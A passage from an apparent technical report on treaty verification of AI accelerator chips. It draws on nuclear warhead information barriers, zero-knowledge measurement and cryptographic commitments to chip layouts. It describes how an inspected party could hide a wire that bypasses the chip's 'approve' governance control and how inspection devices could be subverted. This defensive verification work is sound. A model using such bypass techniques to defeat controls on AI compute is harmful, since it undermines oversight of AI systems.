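Darroch noted in 2013 that Britain had too few skilled people to fill the posts at the Huawei centre, GCHQ and the ministries. The shortage would be worse for accelerators, because most people who can read an accelerator design have ties to the chip industry.

But the laboratory needs people who can trace control signals and prove that no route bypasses *approve*, not people who could design a better accelerator. Engineers who check designs for phone, car or network chips have these skills, and some of them have no tie to the accelerator business. They would take longer than accelerator engineers to understand the chip, and might miss a trick that an insider would recognise. A few retired accelerator engineers could train them without reading any current design.

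The designer could also prepare a proof that only *approve* can start the cores, leaving the laboratory to check it. Checking a proof takes fewer experts than finding one, though the laboratory would still have to make sure that the proof was about the real netlist.

### Dividing the design

A leak cannot be undone, so the usual safeguard is to divide the design so that nobody sees all of it. Suppose each reader has a 1 per cent chance of leaking what they have seen. If four people each read the entire chip, there is about a 4 per cent chance of a leak, and any leak exposes the whole design. If the designer instead divides the chip into 20 blocks and two different people read each block, the chance that at least one of the 40 readers leaks rises to 33 per cent, but each leak exposes only a twentieth of the design. The expected loss falls from 4 per cent of the design to 2 per cent.

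Some blocks are more valuable than others, which that sum does not account for. An accelerator such as the H100 repeats the same computing core more than a hundred times, so the two people who read the core would know much of what a rival wants. It would be better to divide the chip by value. Many people could read the control circuits, while only two or three read the core and answer one narrow question, such as whether it ever runs instructions that the scheduler did not send.

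Dividing the design among teams also helps an inspected party that wants to cheat. In the example, it could put the comparison that produces *d* in the memory controller, where it would look like an ordinary address check, and label the wire into the scheduler as a power-saving signal. The memory team would have no reason to object. The scheduler team would see *approve* combined with another signal, but a real scheduler has many inputs, and the team could not see where this one came from.

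The remedy is to make the designer state in writing what every wire between two blocks does. One team checks that the block sending the signal behaves as stated, another checks that the receiving block is safe if the statement is true, and a small group compares the two teams' findings without looking inside either block. Engineers already use this method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, to verify designs too large to examine at once. In the example, the designer would have to state that *d* never starts a job, and the team checking the scheduler could see that *d* does start jobs. The method works only if the teams cover every block and every wire, including those that seem unrelated to starting jobs.

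### Suspicion that the laboratory has been captured

Neither state is likely to accept a laboratory simply because it is in a neutral country. For decades many governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned it since 1970 and had weakened machines it sold. Who employs the laboratory also matters. Ernst & Young's audits supported the British government's confidence that the Huawei centre was independent, but the government was also the centre's customer and had the final say on its board, a power that rival states would not have.

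A mixed team partly solves this, because a bypass is easy to demonstrate. A reader who claims to have found one can name the register and the value, and the laboratory can try it on a real chip in front of both sides. If the job starts without a licence, the claim is true. One side therefore cannot easily block a rival's chips with invented findings, and the laboratory does not need a majority of honest readers. One competent reader whom the suspicious side trusts would be enough for each block of the design, provided that they can publish a dissent. The designer, however, worries that this reader might find a real flaw and report it to an intelligence service at home instead of to the laboratory.

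The two sides could test a laboratory's competence by planting bypasses in practice designs and counting how many it finds. This tests honesty much less well, since a captured laboratory could find every planted bypass and ignore the real one. Cryptographic protocols can remove the need for a third party, but the version that Liu and colleagues built for circuit vendors assumes that both sides follow the protocol. A treaty laboratory cannot assume this of the designer.

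## Information barriers in nuclear warhead inspections

Britain's nuclear weapons scientists considered having a trusted third party, a few "privileged inspectors" with access to classified information, check warheads before dismantlement. They concluded that this was incompatible with national security, according to *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review of the British programme. They worked instead on information barriers, which replace the third party with a machine. The machine measures something secret and shows the inspectors only an agreed result, such as a green or red light.

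Past arms treaties mostly limited missiles and bombers. Any agreement to reduce whole stockpiles would require inspectors to monitor the warheads themselves, as *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) points out. They would have to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, because otherwise the host (the inspected state) could dismantle a dummy and keep the real weapon.

A detector outside the container can pick up radiation from the warhead. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at its own energies, so a plot of how many rays arrive at each energy, called a spectrum, identifies the isotopes inside. The spectrum also reveals much of the design, because an analyst can use the heights of the peaks and the background between them to work out the shape of the plutonium or uranium and the thickness of the layers around it. Scientists at Britain's Atomic Weapons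 Establishment doubted that they could release even selected parts of a spectrum, telling Anderson and colleagues that any useful part would be too sensitive.

But inspectors who learn too little are easy to fool. In an American trial in 1967, inspectors followed the dismantlement of 72 objects, 40 real weapons and 32 fakes. Those with the least access judged fewer than half of the objects correctly, and those with the most access about 80 per cent. The hosts also tried to cheat in 80 of the measurements of plutonium and uranium leaving the process, and the inspectors caught them three times at most.

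### From detector to green light

A design that the American engineers J. K. Wolford and G. K. White presented in 2000 shows the main parts of an information barrier. The host places the sealed container in front of a gamma-ray detector. A tungsten iris between them opens and closes to let through as much radiation as the detector can handle. The design hides the size of the opening from the inspectors, who could otherwise combine it with the measuring time to estimate the strength of the source.

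The detector turns each gamma ray into an electrical pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. A simple computer, with most of its components on one circuit board, sorts the pulses into a spectrum and compares it with the agreed criteria. An opaque, grounded metal enclosure surrounds the electronics, because an eavesdropper might reconstruct the data from the faint radio signals they give off. A one-way link, such as an optical fibre, carries the answer to a simple display and prevents anyone from sending commands back.

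Designers usually keep the spectrum in memory that loses its contents without power. If someone opens the enclosure, for example, a circuit called a security watchdog can erase the spectrum by cutting the power. The device also clears its memory after each container, so no data remains for the next user to find.

Yes-or-no answers can still leak a secret if the inspectors can choose the questions. Suppose a device reports whether a container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium, and the inspectors know that the mass is below 8 kilograms. If they could reset the threshold after each answer to halve the remaining range, ten answers would give them the mass to within 8 grams. The parties therefore have to fix the threshold before the first measurement.

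### Attributes and templates

An attribute check tests whether an item has properties the parties agreed on in advance, such as containing more than a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium. A template check tests whether its radiation matches that of an item the inspectors have already accepted. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States built a system for each. TRADS, from 1999, estimates the isotopes and minimum mass of plutonium and reports only whether they match the declaration. TRIS, from 2001, compares an item's gamma spectrum with a stored one. According to NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, both keep the secret data in a computer inside a steel enclosure designed to reveal tampering.

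The two methods differ in which deceptions they would catch:

| Item in the container | Plutonium attribute check | Template check |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium warhead of the declared type | Accepts | Accepts |
| Plutonium warhead of another type | Accepts | Rejects, if the radiation differs enough |
| Lump of weapons-grade plutonium above the minimum mass | Accepts | Rejects, unless the host copies the radiation pattern |
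| Warhead with some plutonium removed, but still above the minimum | Accepts | Rejects, if the loss exceeds the measurement error |
| Plutonium from ordinary reactor fuel | Rejects | Rejects |
| Weapon containing only uranium | Rejects | Accepts, if a template for that type exists |

Attribute checks also depend on assumptions about the object being inspected. NNSA reports that when American and British scientists tested TRADS on a realistic mock warhead in 2013, they found that the system's mass estimate relied crucially on a specific set of assumptions. In blind tests in 2005 on objects in sealed containers, each technique confirmed some of the declared attributes, but none confirmed them all.

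A template check is stricter, but inspectors need a reason to trust the item used to make the template. The usual solution is to choose a weapon at random from those deployed on missiles or aircraft, on the assumption that a state would not arm its own forces with fakes. CIVET, an early barrier from Brookhaven National Laboratory, relied on this approach. Its designers planned to encrypt the template with two keys, one held by each side, so that neither could read or change it alone.

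A US government study from 1996 and 1997 suggested another way to make a template. The host would present many items that it declared to be the same type, and the inspectors would choose a few. A computer would check that their spectra were similar enough and store the average, again under two locks. This would show that the chosen items resembled one another, but if the host presented only fakes of the same design, the inspectors would accept a fake as their template.

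Chip inspectors could not rely so easily on a randomly chosen reference chip. A state needs its deployed warheads to work, which is a reason to believe they are genuine. But an accelerator containing the hidden wire *d* from the running example still works for its owner. A chip chosen at random from a data centre would be one the host uses, but its design could still contain a backdoor.

### The Trilateral Initiative

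In September 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began a joint project to let the agency monitor weapons material the two countries no longer needed. They reviewed every method the IAEA already used to check nuclear material and found that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. So they decided to build an information barrier, as Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo recount in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

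The partners decided not to check whether an item was a warhead or had come from one, because they thought this posed too great a risk to secrets. Their device would check three attributes: that plutonium was present, that it contained no more than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, and that its mass exceeded a minimum set for each facility. A low share of plutonium-240 distinguishes weapons-grade plutonium from most of the plutonium in spent reactor fuel.

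The device measured the ratio of plutonium isotopes with a gamma-ray detector and estimated the plutonium's mass by counting neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons in small bursts, so the number of neutrons that arrive almost together indicates how much plutonium-240 is present. The device then used the isotope ratio to calculate the total plutonium mass. Weapons-grade plutonium emits about 60,000 neutrons per second per kilogram, compared with about one for weapons-grade uranium, which may help explain why the partners did little work on uranium.

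They built and demonstrated a prototype. In 2002 their working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from checking plutonium this way. Outsiders could not test that claim, because the technical report was still confidential when Cliff and colleagues wrote about it in 2010.

The project ended in 2002 after nearly 200 meetings, mainly for political reasons. The Americans wanted to submit whole warhead cores, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative could not get permission from Moscow to negotiate an agreement, and new governments in both countries had other priorities.

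The partners had still not settled how inspectors could be sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment, or what would happen after a red light. The cause could be a fake, a faulty detector or an unusual but genuine item, and the inspectors could not look at the data to find out which. A chipmaker whose genuine accelerator failed a test of this kind would have to choose between looking guilty and revealing more of its design.

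### The UK-Norway device

In 2007, alongside their access exercises, Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together. They first used prototypes in the 2009 exercise, when host staff measured sealed containers while the inspectors watched. The prototypes confirmed the declared material all four times, according to NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012). Because the exercise used cobalt as a stand-in for plutonium, the result mainly tested the procedure.

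The later version checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold. It runs on batteries and uses standard commercial components. In autumn 2012 the team tested it at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on plutonium samples of several hundred grams, with inspectors from Euratom present. The team then improved the calculation and tested again in 2014 on internationally recognised reference samples, as Norway and the United Kingdom report in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015).

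The team wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version would be easier to check. Ada is fairly easy to read, but a compiler must translate it into the instructions the device runs, and a malicious compiler could add extra ones. Assembly language corresponds almost line for line to those instructions but is harder to follow.

The two governments call the device a research tool and say several factors would make it difficult to use in a real inspection. It doesn't measure mass, and the inspectors could not have set a threshold in the exercise because the host had not declared one. Even a device that also measured mass would show only that an item was consistent with a warhead. The participants did not solve what they called the "initialisation problem", the difficulty of establishing that the first item is the declared weapon. They also assumed, for the exercise, that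 somebody had already checked the equipment for tampering.

### Who handles the device last

In authentication, the inspectors gain confidence that a device gives accurate results and that nobody has altered it. They worry about a circuit that turns the light green whenever the host wants. In certification, the host assures itself that the device is safe and will not leak secrets through a hidden sensor, memory or transmitter.

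These checks conflict because whichever side examines the device second could alter it, the host during certification or the inspectors during authentication. The host will not let a device that has left its control near a warhead. The inspectors also cannot take the device home after the inspection, because it might still contain a trace of the spectrum.

Testing the device on known samples would not prove that it is trustworthy. A host could add a circuit that reports a match only when a second, harmless-looking radioactive source is nearby. Like the backdoor in the accelerator, the circuit would stay dormant in every test that did not include the secret signal.

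The Trilateral Initiative considered two ways around this problem. The IAEA could build the device and let the two states review it, but the review might take as long as 18 months. The partners preferred to have the states build several copies. The IAEA would then take away a sample to examine and seal the rest. Britain and Norway used the same idea for seals in 2010.

Suppose the host builds ten devices, and the inspectors randomly pick five to take apart and one of the remaining five to use. If the host alters all ten, the inspectors will find out. Its best option is to alter only one, which then has a 10 per cent chance of being used and a 50 per cent chance of being taken apart. This holds only if the inspectors can recognise the alteration and nobody tampers with the chosen device later.

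Joint design makes alterations easier to recognise, because both sides know what each part is for. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend that, before building anything, the two sides agree a thorough specification covering the data the device collects and every detail of its hardware and software. American and British laboratories later took the same approach to a doorway radiation monitor, so that the host could certify it and the inspectors could authenticate it together. The Atomic Weapons Establishment favours short, purpose-written software that both sides can read and, if possible, prove correct mathematically.

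The processor that runs the software is harder to check. A modern chip in a measuring device may contain millions of transistors, any of which could be part of a backdoor. Inspectors would face a smaller version of the problem that the treaty on accelerators is supposed to solve.

One remedy is to use very old processors. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a device built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early home computers. It has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. Inspectors can also buy one made decades ago, when nobody could have known that it would be used in a warhead inspection. Such a processor works well for comparing a few peaks in a spectrum, but a barrier that compared images of an accelerator with its secret layout would need far more computing power.

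### Detectors that never record the secret

In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* to keep secret information out of the measurement altogether. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a protocol that convinces someone a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In their version, the statement is that a candidate warhead is the same as a trusted template.

The host shines a beam of fast neutrons through each object at a bank of detectors. A simple type of detector contains tiny liquid droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Fewer neutrons get through where the object is thick or dense, so fewer bubbles form there. The pattern of bubbles is a kind of shadow picture, which on its own would reveal the design.

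Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with the difference between an agreed total and the count expected from a genuine warhead. Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 bubbles. If one detector would collect 300 behind a genuine warhead and another would collect 450, the host preloads them with 700 and 550. After the measurement, every detector behind a genuine warhead contains about 1,000, and the inspectors see a uniform result. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge methods, compares this with laying a photograph over its own negative, which produces a flat grey.

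Inspectors must also learn nothing from the random variation in the counts. Neutron counts vary around their average by roughly its square root. If the host put exactly 700 bubbles in one detector and 550 in the other, only the neutrons from the measurement would vary. The final count would then vary more in the detector that collects 450, and inspectors could work out the pattern by repeating the test many times. The host therefore creates the preload with neutrons, so that it varies in the same random way. The preload and the measurement are then both Poisson variables, with averages of *N* − *t* and *t*, and their sum is a Poisson variable with average *N* whatever the value of *t*.

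A dishonest host could try to preload the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets, and the inspectors decide at random which one goes behind the template and which behind the candidate. If one set matches the real warhead and the other matches the fake, the inspectors have an even chance of placing them the wrong way round, in which case both pictures will show differences. After ten rounds with fresh detectors, the host's chance of escaping detection falls below one in a thousand.

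The inspectors are not allowed to count the bubbles before the measurement, because the preload alone would reveal the secret. The protocol also protects the secret only if the host is honest and careful. If the host places a genuine warhead slightly off centre, for example, its edges will appear in the result. The inspectors also still need a genuine template. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) stresses that measurements of this kind are useless without one.

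The first experiment, reported in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), used metal cubes instead of nuclear material. Matching objects gave the flat result the theory predicts, with up to 1,200 bubbles per detector. At that count, random variation is about 35 bubbles, or 3 per cent, so a single detector could easily miss a change of 1 or 2 per cent. Counting 10,000 bubbles would reduce the variation to 1 per cent without revealing anything more about an honest host's warhead. The researchers called for tests with more bubbles, other neutron energies and real nuclear material.

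### Foils, analogue circuits and a possible leak

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed a related method that distinguishes isotopes better. They send a broad beam of X-rays through the warhead, and each isotope absorbs rays at particular energies. The remaining rays strike an "encrypting foil" containing the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host. The foil gives off radiation that depends on its own composition and the warhead's, and a single-pixel detector records it. Inspectors compare the readings from the template and the candidate, but cannot separate the warhead's contribution from the foil's. In a 2017 experiment, researchers used this method to tell stand-in "genuine" objects from "hoax" ones.

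*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reports a version that uses neutrons instead of X-rays. The team compared objects from three angles (0, 45 and 90 degrees) because a fake that matches from one direction may not match from another. But the neutron spectra in such experiments contain a lot of data, and a host may struggle to prove that they contain no secrets.

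In 2026 a team from MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reduced this risk with a circuit that has no digital parts in its signal path (Kowitt, Moore et al., *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*). A generator fires a burst of neutrons through the object. Slower neutrons arrive later, so arrival time indicates energy. The circuit admits pulses only during time windows the parties have agreed on. It keeps time with a capacitor that charges at a steady rate after each burst. One comparator opens the window when the voltage reaches a set level, and another closes it at a higher level. Technicians can set these times to within 10 nanoseconds. A row of lights shows the number of neutrons counted.

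The circuit has about 500 components, each large enough to X-ray or test individually, and the raw detector signal passes through only 15 of them. In the demonstration, the team used highly enriched uranium plates as the template and depleted uranium plates as the hoax. Repeated measurements of the enriched plates agreed, and the depleted plates gave a clearly different result. The inspectors saw counts from only two time windows, and a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness prevented them from inferring the plates' properties from those counts.

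Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a malicious component during manufacture or shipping. They did not work out a certification procedure or a way to authenticate the detector, power supply, cables and neutron generator connected to the circuit. They also demonstrated the circuit only with flat plates, not a warhead. But the remaining task is much smaller than checking millions of transistors, and both sides could do it with ordinary laboratory equipment.

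Interest in these methods extends beyond the United States and its allies. Kowitt and colleagues cite a recent study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines the same physical approach with an interactive zero-knowledge protocol and deep learning. However, there is no treaty under which any of these devices would be used. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

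Single-pixel measurements may also reveal more than their designers expected. One reading gives only the average share of X-rays that pass through the object, and many different objects could produce the same average. But *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) shows that a computer can reconstruct an object's internal structure from a limited number of such readings, even noisy ones. The paper's simulations concentrated on rotationally symmetric objects, a reasonable first model of a warhead.

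Their calculation leaves out the encrypting foil, so it doesn't show that inspectors could break the complete system. The foil would make that harder, but if the same foil stayed in place for every reading, its effect might largely cancel out when the inspectors compared them. The MIT scheme in principle lets inspectors request a reading from any direction, and each new direction gives them more information. A host could limit the number of readings, but each refusal would also remove a chance to catch a fake that matches only from certain angles.

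## Cryptographic commitments to a chip design

The inspected party could swap in a false file before a visit, so inspectors need a record of the design from before they asked to see it. However, the designer will not give them a copy to keep. A cryptographic commitment can satisfy both sides because it is a short value that fixes a file's contents without revealing them.

The designer takes the design file *m*, picks a long random number *r*, and computes

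*C* = H(*r*, *m*)

where H is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string that looks random. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 32 bytes. The designer gives *C* to the inspectors and keeps *r* and *m* secret. To open the commitment later, it hands over *r* and *m*, and the inspectors repeat the calculation and check that they get *C*.

The commitment is hiding if someone who has only *C* can learn nothing about *m*. It is binding if the designer cannot find a second file that, with any random number, also gives *C*. Finding two inputs with the same 256-bit hash by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

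Mathematicians sometimes find shortcuts to breaking hash functions. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, note that researchers produced two different PDF documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. That attack requires constructing both files together, so it would help a designer that had prepared a clean file and a dirty one before depositing *C*. It would not help a designer replace a file it had already committed to, which is a much harder problem.

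Rival states may also distrust each other's hash functions. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* proposes computing an American hash and a Russian one and joining the results end to end. The commitment then stays binding if either function is sound. Hiding is harder to ensure, because the other side sees both results and a weakness in either function could leak information. Philippe and colleagues point to more complex combinations that keep each property as long as one of the functions has it.

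### Depositing the commitment before manufacture

Suppose a treaty requires the designer to deposit *C* before the foundry makes the masks. Two years later, inspectors ask to see the circuit that starts jobs. The deposit keeps the inspected party from passing off a copy of the layout with the wire *d* removed, because the edited file would not match *C*. The inspected party has to decide what to declare before it knows what the inspectors will ask.

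A designer could get around a commitment by depositing several for the same chip and later opening whichever one suited the question. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (2026), which describes a way to prove who owns a chip layout, addresses a similar trick by requiring the owner to register a commitment to its secret key before releasing the layout and counting only the earliest valid record for each design. A treaty register could apply the same rule to each version of a chip.

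Philippe and colleagues also have the inspected party include a random number from the inspectors in the data it hashes. This proves that the commitment is newer than the number, and the inspectors' dated receipt proves that it is older than the masks. Including the number also leaves the inspected party less time to search for two files with the same hash.

### Opening one tile at a time

Opening *C* requires the designer to reveal the whole file. To reveal only part of it, the designer can divide the layout into tiles and build a Merkle tree, which combines the tiles' hashes into one.

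With four tiles, the designer first hashes each tile with its own random value, giving *h*₁ to *h*₄. It then hashes these in pairs to get *a* = H(*h*₁, *h*₂) and *b* = H(*h*₃, *h*₄), and computes the root, H(*a*, *b*). The designer gives the inspectors only the root. To open tile 3, the designer hands over the tile, its random value, *h*₄ and *a*. The inspectors compute *h*₃, hash it with *h*₄ to get *b*, hash *a* with *b*, and check the result against the root. They learn nothing about the other three tiles.

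An accelerator needs a bigger tree but the same steps. An 800-square-millimetre die, 32 millimetres by 25, divides into 80,000 square tiles 0.1 millimetres on a side. Sixteen levels of pairing can cover only 65,536 tiles, so the tree needs 17. Each opening therefore includes 17 neighbouring hashes, called siblings, which take up 544 bytes at 32 bytes each. The tile's own file is far larger, since a tile holds about a million transistors on average.

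Each tile also needs a fixed place in the tree. Otherwise the designer could put clean and dirty versions of the same tile in different places and open whichever it preferred. Philippe and colleagues solved this problem for declarations of North Korea's nuclear sites. The United States wanted a complete declaration at the start of negotiations, but North Korea had reason to fear that it would serve as a list of targets. The researchers laid a grid of about 151,200 points over the country and used each point's coordinates, written in binary, as directions through the tree, with 0 for left and 1 for right. Points with no site received a commitment to "nothing", so the tree did not reveal the number of sites.

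The same method works on a die. Nine binary digits give a tile's column and eight give its row, and these 17 digits specify the left or right turns through the hash tree to the tile's place. The 51,072 unused places hold commitments to an empty value. *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for data markets, also includes each item's position in its hash. It labels the hashes of items differently from the hashes that join them, so a cheat can't pass off a pair of hashes as an item's contents.

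The designer can also divide each tile by layer. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so this would make up to 8 million items, and an opening would need up to 23 sibling hashes, or 736 bytes. The designer could then show inspectors the metal layers that carry the *approve* wire and hide the transistor layers beneath them, which would protect more of the foundry's process rules.

### Why each tile needs its own random value

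Much of a chip is predictable. Designers fill large areas with memory, and according to Tech Design Forum's *The three critical data validation points in a design flow*, suppliers distribute memories and standard gates as ready-made layouts, which designers include in the final file. An inspector with ties to another customer of the same foundry might already have the memory layout.

Without random values, that inspector could hash a guess at a tile and compare the result with a sibling hash revealed when a neighbouring tile was opened. Suppose the memory pattern repeats every 100 nanometres in one direction and every 200 in the other, on a 1-nanometre grid. The pattern can fall across a tile in only 20,000 ways, and a laptop could try them all. Identical tiles would also have identical hashes, so inspectors could map the repeated parts of the chip without guessing.

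A separate 32-byte random value for each tile prevents both attacks, because the inspector would have to guess the random value as well as the contents. A single random value for the whole chip would fail as soon as the designer opened any tile, because opening a tile reveals its random value.

### Random tiles and chosen tiles

If inspectors open 100 tiles at random, they see 0.125 per cent of the die. Their chance of finding an alteration depends on how many tiles it affects, as with reading random blocks of a netlist.

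| Tiles altered | Chance of opening at least one, with 100 random tiles | With 1,000 random tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 per cent | 1.25 per cent |
| 80 (0.1 per cent of the die) | 10 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 800 (1 per cent) | 63 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |
| 4,000 (5 per cent) | 99.4 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |

Random openings are good at exposing a crude fake, such as a file where the designer drew the secure processor properly and filled the rest with copied or meaningless shapes. They would also probably catch a change to every computing core. But the comparison that produces *d* needs only a few hundred transistors and would easily fit in one tile. To have a 50% chance of finding it, inspectors would have to open half the chip.

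Inspectors also learn more than the area opened suggests. Suppose a chip has 100 identical cores that together cover half the die, and each core takes up 400 tiles. About 50 of the 100 random tiles would fall inside cores and, because the cores are identical, would show about 12 per cent of the core's design. A treaty would therefore need to limit how much of each distinct block inspectors may open across all inspections.

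The designer may also suspect that inspectors are choosing valuable tiles and calling the choice random. To prevent this, each side can commit to a secret number by depositing the number's hash. Both sides then reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the tiles. Neither can steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's.

Inspectors should choose some tiles deliberately, starting with the governance feature and its boundary. If the secure processor takes up half a percent of the die, it fills 400 tiles. If those tiles form a 20-by-20 square, another 84 tiles border it. Opening all 484 would reveal 0.6 percent of the die, and if the processor's design were open, the designer would already have published most of that.

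The inspectors can follow the *approve* wire from the border. Each opened tile shows where wires cross its edges, so they know which tile to request next, and the shapes on either side of an edge must line up. When they reach the gate that starts jobs, they would see that *d* also feeds into it. Ruling out a second route to the cores would still require opening much more of the chip or proving a statement about the closed tiles.

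Philippe and colleagues allow for requests prompted by intelligence. If the United States suspected an undeclared site in North Korea, it could send the coordinates, and North Korea could prove whether its declaration included that place. Chip inspectors with a tip about one corner of a die could ask for the tiles there in the same way.

### What the deposit does not prove

A commitment does not prove that the file is accurate or that the design is good. The designer could commit to a layout with no governance feature, or to one with both the feature and a way to bypass it, and the 32 bytes would look just as random. Inspectors can learn what the file contains only by opening it or by receiving a proof about it.

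A commitment also does not show that the foundry made the chip from the committed file. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a survey of problems in building secure processors that outsiders can check, lists this as an open question. It suggests microscope imaging and a public record of each stage of manufacture. Until someone compares the silicon with the committed layout, a designer could commit to a clean file and send the foundry a different one.

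False declarations are a worse problem for chips than for warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* argues that the United States and Russia have strong reasons to keep their warhead databases accurate, because a false entry could lead them to lose track of a weapon. A chip designer could keep a false layout for treaty purposes without disrupting its work, since its engineers and the foundry would still use the real one.

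### Which file to deposit

Changing a single bit of a file completely changes its hash. Tech Design Forum's *Layout-database file control* treats this as a drawback for chip layouts, because two files can describe the same shapes in different bytes. An honest designer might fail the check just by saving the layout again in another program. The parties could agree on a standard form before hashing, for example by merging overlapping shapes, sorting them and removing dates and names. The designer should also archive the exact file, since the design software may not produce the same one twice.

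After the designer submits a layout, the foundry adds dummy shapes to keep each layer even and may insert the real contents of licensed blocks. According to the industry site Design & Reuse, mask data also combine several of the layout's layers and include optical corrections, so engineers cannot compare them directly with the submitted file. The foundry would therefore need to deposit its own commitment to the completed layout, before optical correction, because the finished chip should resemble that version. This also lets each company keep its own secrets, but it brings the foundry's government into the treaty.

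Late revisions also complicate inspection. Hickey's *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a small processor that he built with AI agents, submitted to a shared production run on 10 August 2026, and revised before the run closed. The revision increased the number of flip-flops, which each store one bit, from 902 to 1,468. Hickey had traced which flip-flops in the first version's layout came from mathematically checked sources, but had not repeated the analysis on the final version. A treaty inspector who examined only the first deposit would make the same omission, with worse consequences.

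Every revision therefore needs its own deposit before the foundry makes the new masks. In the warhead scheme, each new record contains the previous commitment, so a state cannot alter or drop an earlier record without detection. Commitments to successive chip versions could form a similar chain.

The designer can make revisions easier to check by keeping the same random values for unchanged tiles. Any branch of the tree without a change then has the same hash in both versions, so inspectors can compare branches to find the changed tiles without opening the unchanged ones. Changed tiles need new random values, because opening a tile's old version would otherwise reveal the value that hides the new one. The drawback for the designer is that inspectors learn which parts of the chip it altered.

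### Keeping the records and the secret key

Since a commitment reveals nothing about the design, every party to the treaty can hold a copy, and no one needs a guarded archive. The designer signs each commitment so that it cannot later deny having made it. The files are tiny. For the warhead scheme, 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would take up an estimated 22.3 gigabytes, including the answers to inspectors' questions.

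Competitors could still infer from the timing of a deposit that a new chip was about to go into production, and they might take a string of revisions as a sign that it had problems. Companies could avoid this by making one deposit a month whether or not they had anything to declare. Each deposit would be the root of a hash tree with a fixed place for every product number, and the unused places would hold commitments to an empty value.

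The parties should also choose a hash function that suits the proofs they will need later. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* reports that proving in zero knowledge that one item belongs to a Merkle tree takes about 826,000 elementary equations with SHA-256, but 4,050 with Poseidon, a function designed for such proofs. Changing the function after the deposit would require making a new commitment and showing that it covered the same file.

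Separate random values for 80,000 tiles would take up about 2.6 megabytes. The warhead scheme instead derives every value from one secret key, so the designer needs to protect only the key. Opening one item reveals that item's random value but not the key.

If the designer loses the key, it can never open any commitment that depends on that key. Inspectors could not tell whether the designer had lost the key or was refusing to open the commitment, so a treaty would probably have to treat both as violations. The designer should keep several copies of the key. It could give one to a bank or a neutral government at little risk, because the key alone contains no information about the chip. Someone who stole the key could test guesses about predictable tiles whose hashes had appeared in earlier openings, but could not reconstruct a novel circuit. The designer, or any company that buys it, must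 also keep the design files for as long as the chips are in use.

### Uses in the chip industry

Chip companies already use hashes and simpler checksums, mostly to catch errors. The University of Chicago's *Exporting to GDSII Format in MOSIS Design Process* tells designers to calculate a checksum of their layout before sending it to MOSIS, a service that arranges small production runs. Such a checksum catches a damaged file, but a cheat can easily make two files with the same checksum.

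Microchip's *3.6 Digests* describes a stronger check in PolarFire FPGAs, which are user-configurable chips. The chip computes SHA-256 hashes of the design loaded into it so that the owner can detect changes. This would suit a governance feature with a public configuration, since inspectors could compare the hash with that of the published design. But the chip calculates its own hash, so inspectors would have to trust it to report the hash correctly.

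Commitments to secret designs are more recent. Liu and colleagues register each circuit block in a shared ledger under a unique identifier, and note that earlier similar projects mostly tracked chips after manufacture. In *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026), Shen, Huang and Jin have a vendor commit to a secret circuit, prove that it does what the buyer wants, and open the commitment at the sale. Both are research systems for circuit blocks, and neither has handled a complete accelerator layout.

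The closest treaty proposal for AI concerned software. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) suggested that inspectors keep hashes of the code in military systems such as drones so that they could later detect changes. Those inspectors would already have examined the code that mattered. A chip inspector would be in a weaker position, holding a commitment to a design that nobody on the inspecting side had yet seen.

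## Comparing manufactured chips with a hidden layout

A commitment holds the inspected party to one layout, but the foundry may have manufactured another. To find out, inspectors need to take chips from a data centre and compare the silicon with the committed layout. Laboratories can already do this for older chips when their staff are allowed to read the layout, but treaty inspectors would need the result without seeing it.

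### Stripping and photographing a sample

The laboratory first cuts through a spare sample from top to bottom to find the thickness and material of each layer, which determine how to remove it. The staff then strip the chip layer by layer, as in a teardown, and photograph it with an electron microscope. They take up to 1,000 pictures of each layer, according to *CRESS* (2026), a study of attacks that use reverse engineering. Unlike a rival doing a teardown, they have the layout, so they can line up the joined pictures with it and know what each one should show.

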